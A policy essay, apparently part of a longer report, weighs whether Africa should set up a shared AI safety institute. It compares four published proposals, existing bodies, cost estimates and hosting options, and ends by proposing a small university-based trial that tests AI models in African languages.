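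Two of the compact's subjects, disclosure and independent checks, match gaps in Africa's position. On disclosure, African negotiators could ask that warnings about dangerous models reach governments outside the G20 and the institute network. On independent checks, they could ask that evaluators test a model in the main languages of the countries where a company sells it. Both requests are short enough to fit in a communiqué. If the African Union and South Africa make them together and neither appears in the final text, it will be fair to conclude that coordination was not the main obstacle.

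## Should Africa have its own AI safety institute?

Africa should probably have its own AI safety institute if it starts as a small team that tests AI models in African languages and gives the results to regulators. The case for a large continental institute is weaker, because its supporters have not found anyone to pay for it and AI companies would not have to let it examine their models. As of early December 2026, no African government appears to run a dedicated AI safety institute, although one standards authority has started something similar.

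### Four proposals

Four publications propose a shared African body for AI safety:

| Proposal | Main work | Host | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues: a safety institute | Test models, study risks, advise on policy | Not named | Companies and non-profits |
| Wiaterek and colleagues: a working group, then a task force | Agree on a regional position, then check AI models in use | Africa AI Council for the group, undecided for the task force | Not stated |
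| Timcke: a safety institute | Study how AI shifts power, and align countries' policies | Not named | Not stated |
| Orembo: a regional safety institute | Pool experts and produce evidence from African settings | African Union | Not stated |

The most detailed is the white paper by Segun and colleagues, who make the institute part of a five-point plan:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms.
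2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI through online courses, school lessons and media campaigns.
4. Build an early warning system for AI-generated fakes and organised manipulation, with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, for all 55 members and for at least ten years.

The institute would test models developed in Africa and try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models too. It would also set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as misinformation. The annual forum would report on incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the continent.

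Segun and colleagues would seek the institute's funding from companies and non-profits. A company could then fund the institute that tests its products while negotiating their terms of sale with the forum. The institute would need to strictly limit such donations or ban them.

The early warning system would look for harmful content on social media, messaging services and radio in real time, and a government could use it to find its critics. The white paper describes how Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems in 2022 so that it could delete posts. The system would be safer if journalists and civil society groups ran it and limited it to public posts.

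Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Africa AI Council, Smart Africa's coordinating body, immediately form a working group from existing experts. The group would advise the Council, represent it abroad and help create a permanent task force, which would check that AI models used in Africa met its safety standards. The task force could build on organisations such as the ILINA Program, which one of the three authors coordinates. As countries set up their own safety units, the task force would become a forum for sharing what they had learned. Nineteen months after the proposal, none of the Council's working groups is specifically about safety.

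Timcke's *Towards Tech Self-Determination* makes a more political argument. Africa imports almost all its digital technology, and the technical standards built into it act as a kind of "shadow regulation" that Africans did not choose. An institute would therefore study who gains power from an AI system as well as whether it works. Timcke admits that African institutions struggle to investigate frontier models before release, and warns that the institute could end up legitimising companies' plans.

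Orembo wants the institute to operate through the African Union because few of Africa's 54 countries could run a sophisticated testing body alone. As an example of the evidence it might collect, she cites cases reported by the UN's scientific panel in which machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides", a mistake that tests in English would not reveal.

All four proposals come from the same small group of researchers. All four recommend that African countries share expertise, and they differ mainly on who should host the work and how political it should be.

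### What exists in December 2026

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town does some of the research that an institute would do. But it is a university centre with no public powers, so it cannot require a company to hand over a model or a ministry to answer its questions.

The newest body is the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Eswatini, a small kingdom in southern Africa. The country's standards authority and AICE Africa, an organisation that promotes AI adoption and skills, launched it on 27 October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the centre will begin with the authority's own operations, including a new AI platform for handling certificates and inspections. Training for auditors and regulators will come later. The partners also propose a laboratory to test AI systems against international standards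 while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure.

The centre may eventually certify AI systems, but only once it has reliable test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. One of the two standards it plans to use, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company could meet them by keeping good records and assigning clear responsibilities, and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous answers in siSwati, so the laboratory's own tests would matter more than the certificate.

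The partnership also needs a policy on conflicts of interest. AICE Africa's founder, John Kamara, also founded a studio that has supported more than 60 start-ups in five African countries, according to the Milken Institute's *John Kamara*. If any of these start-ups apply for certification, someone without a stake in them should assess the application.

South Africa came closest to creating a national institute. Its government promised a National AI Safety Institute in a draft policy published in the Government Gazette (2026) on 10 April. The institute would study risks and develop safety standards with foreign partners. Sixteen days later, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). ITWeb describes them as AI hallucinations.

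The new draft should reach the cabinet by March 2027, and the public will be able to comment only after that (van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November, officials working on the draft told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it (Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Nobody outside the process can therefore tell whether the institute will remain in the policy, and it is unlikely to open before 2028.

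Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes but has been creating other kinds of bodies. On 30 June 2026, its cabinet set up a standing committee on AI. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft policy that would add a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat. A bill before parliament would create an independent AI commissioner, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The commissioner would be a regulator, while the other bodies would mostly coordinate policy.

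Two Kenyan centres have names similar to that of a safety institute but do different work. JKUAT, a public university, hosts what it calls the national AI hub, which builds skills. The African Centre for Technology Studies has an AI institute for research and innovation, focused mainly on health, farming and technology transfer (Mboyah, in *Kenya’s Inaugural AI Institute to Advance Innovation, Research*).

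Nigeria has no AI-specific law. Digital Policy Alert lists bills that would create an AI commission, a regulatory authority and an institute for AI and robotics studies. The regulator might test models, but the institute would probably be closer to a university department.

### The case for a regional body

The supporters' main argument goes roughly like this:

1. African countries face many of the same risks from AI.
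2. Few Africans have the skills to test advanced models, and most countries have too few to staff an institute.
3. One shared institute would cost less than many national ones.
4. A regional body would have more influence abroad than countries acting separately.
5. African countries should therefore create one together.

The premises are strongest for testing models, and weaker for investigating how governments use them.

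### Do African countries face the same risks?

African governments mostly buy the same foreign models, and many African languages cross borders. A finding that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili is useful in Kenya, Tanzania and several of their neighbours. The same is true of Hausa in Nigeria and Niger. A shared institute could run each test once and send the results to every health ministry that needs them.

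Harms that depend on how an institution uses AI are harder to study from a distance. Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance is not enough because people experience AI's harms in specific local settings, and a similar argument could apply to continental governance. A welfare office in Lusaka may reject people for entirely different reasons than one in Tunis, even if both use the same software.

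Governments also have different interests, and some of them use AI in harmful ways. Segun and colleagues note that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping to arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the police would misuse the cameras. An institute that answered to the African Union would probably be reluctant to investigate a member state's police force. If governments could block its reports, people might even think an abusive system was safe because the institute hadn't criticised it.

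A regional institute could avoid much of this by focusing on models and leaving government surveillance to courts, journalists and rights groups. That would fall short of what Timcke wants, but it would give member states less reason to interfere. The institute should still have the right to publish its results without those states' approval.

### Would sharing experts help?

Africa has a shortage of experts, as officials told the OECD's workshop in Nairobi. A test designer in one country can help regulators in the other 53 at little extra cost, while 54 separate teams would repeat much of each other's work.

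But hiring experts does not create more of them. If the institute paid well, it could hire away the one engineer at a data protection authority who understands machine learning, and the authority would then need the institute's help even more. A university could lose a teacher in the same way.

Part-time posts would reduce this problem. A regulator in Accra could lend an engineer to the institute for three months, and the engineer would return with tests the regulator could use. The institute would still need a few permanent staff to maintain the tests and keep records, but most of its experts could keep their existing jobs.

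Wiaterek and colleagues also expected a regional body to move faster than national ones, since recommended plans for national AI governance run for a year or two, sometimes longer. But the Council has so far not announced the safety task force they proposed. National plans can stall too, as South Africa's experience shows.

### What would it cost?

Britain's AISI shows what a leading institute costs. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million (about $125 million) into the taskforce that became AISI, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The Global Center on AI Governance has 13 people in all. The grants listed earlier for African AI safety work total about $1.37 million, roughly 1% of Britain's initial funding.

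Canada's institute is a more realistic model. The Canadian government set aside C$50 million for it over five years, or about US$7 million a year. That is still far more than the African groups have, but a few large donors or governments could afford it.

A body that only tested models in African languages could cost even less. Here is a rough estimate for one year:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
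| Staff | 20 people at $6,000 a month, twice the Cape Town fellowship's rate | $1,440,000 |
| Use of commercial models | Three models in 25 languages, four times a year | $150,000 |
| Native speakers to check answers | $10,000 for each language | $250,000 |
| Offices, travel and administration | About a third of the other costs | $600,000 |
| Total | | $2,440,000 |

The second line uses Ireri and colleagues' figure of $10 per million tokens and assumes 50 million tokens for each model and language in each round. The other figures are guesses, and experienced engineers might cost much more. Even if doubled, the total would be below Canada's annual budget.

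The African Union's 55 members would each pay about $44,000 a year if they split the $2.44 million cost of a shared institute equally. Five national institutes of the same size would together cost over $12 million a year. A shared institute is therefore cheaper, although countries would save less if each also needed its own staff to apply the results.

The estimate excludes powerful computers, so the institute could not match AISI's most demanding work.

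### Could it get access to frontier models?

Developers do not have to give an African institute access to unreleased models. Orembo points out that even existing institutes mostly rely on voluntary agreements with companies. The European Union has more power, because its AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models for evaluation. The African Union has no comparable law, and a company might risk little by refusing a request from a market that brings in a small share of its revenue.

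This objection is serious for an institute that hopes to find dangerous abilities before a model's release, but much weaker for one that tests released models in African languages, since it could use the same commercial access as any other customer. Azime and colleagues did not need an official institute to run their tests.

Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* describes open models as a suggested route into safety work for countries with few resources, and quotes an estimate that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Testing a finished model would cost an institute far less. With an open-weight model, it could also examine the internal workings and check whether a local developer's changes had weakened the safeguards.

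If the institute can test a model only after release, people may already have used a dangerous model for weeks by the time it reports a problem. The institute should therefore ask companies for early access for one narrow purpose, such as checking safeguards in five major African languages. A company would find that easier to grant than full access, and if it refused, publishing the refusal would give the public useful information.

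### Would it speak for Africa?

A regional institute could probably join the international network, in principle. The EU and France are both members, which is a precedent for admitting both a regional body and one of its member states. An African institute could be a member alongside Kenya and share results with the rest of the continent.

An African AI safety institute's influence would depend on what it could contribute. At the Geneva session on safety, a South African delegate demanded rules that reflected conditions in developing countries. Test results from 25 languages would have made that demand harder to ignore.

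An African AI safety institute would find it much harder to speak for the continent on policy. African researchers disagree about whether to prioritise catastrophic risks, justice or everyday harms, and an institute that had to give a single African view might choose the vaguest one. It would do better to present evidence abroad and let governments and civil society groups argue for their own policies.

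### Should the money go to regulators instead?

A national regulator can fine a company or order it to change a product, while an institute can usually only advise. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Many of the authorities that enforce these laws are short of staff. A country that cannot investigate an ordinary data leak may benefit more from hiring another inspector than from sharing a continental AI safety institute.

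The objection is strongest against creating many new bodies at once, because they would compete for the same few specialists. South Africa's withdrawn draft would have set up a commission, an ethics board, a regulatory authority and an ombudsperson as well as the safety institute. TechCentral called this "bureaucratic ambition" the draft's most striking feature.

Most regulators could not afford to test frontier models themselves, and the tests are useless if nobody acts on them. A country's share of a small institute would cost $44,000 a year, about as much as one or two inspectors. That money would be well spent if the country's regulator used the results to stop a harmful product, but wasted if the regulator had no power over AI suppliers. It would be sensible to let regulators choose some of the tests. If none of them asked for any, donors would know to spend their money elsewhere.

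### Who should host it?

The African Union would give an institute the most legitimacy. All 55 members could have a say, and the continental strategy already proposes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security. But the union is short of money and slow to act. Foreign partners have long paid for most of its programmes, so an institute meant to strengthen self-determination could end up depending on the same donors as the existing groups. African leaders agreed in 2016 to raise money through a 0.2% levy on eligible imports, but years later only a minority of countries were collecting it.

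The African Union's record on new agencies is mixed. It adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, but the agency did not get its first director-general until 2025. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which needed no treaty, opened in January 2017, a year after the union's leaders adopted its statute. An AI institute should also be set up without a treaty, since a six-year delay would leave its original plan out of date. However, governments that have not ratified anything may feel less obliged to pay for it.

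The Africa AI Council could set up an institute faster and has seven technology ministers among its members. But it also includes executives of Google and Microsoft, whose models the institute would test. A university could start one even sooner and would be freer to criticise governments, but it would lack official standing and probably rely on foreign grants.

The best first step is probably a two-year trial at a university, with a written agreement to share results with the African Union and a few national regulators. Kenya could take the findings to the institute network. The team might start with five languages and the models that governments already use, which would cost much less than the full institute. It could present its first results in July 2027 at the AI safety summit that Eswatini's centre plans to host, according to the allAfrica report. By the end, the African Union would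 know whether the tests had changed any regulator's decision, and could use that to judge whether a permanent institute was worth its members' money.
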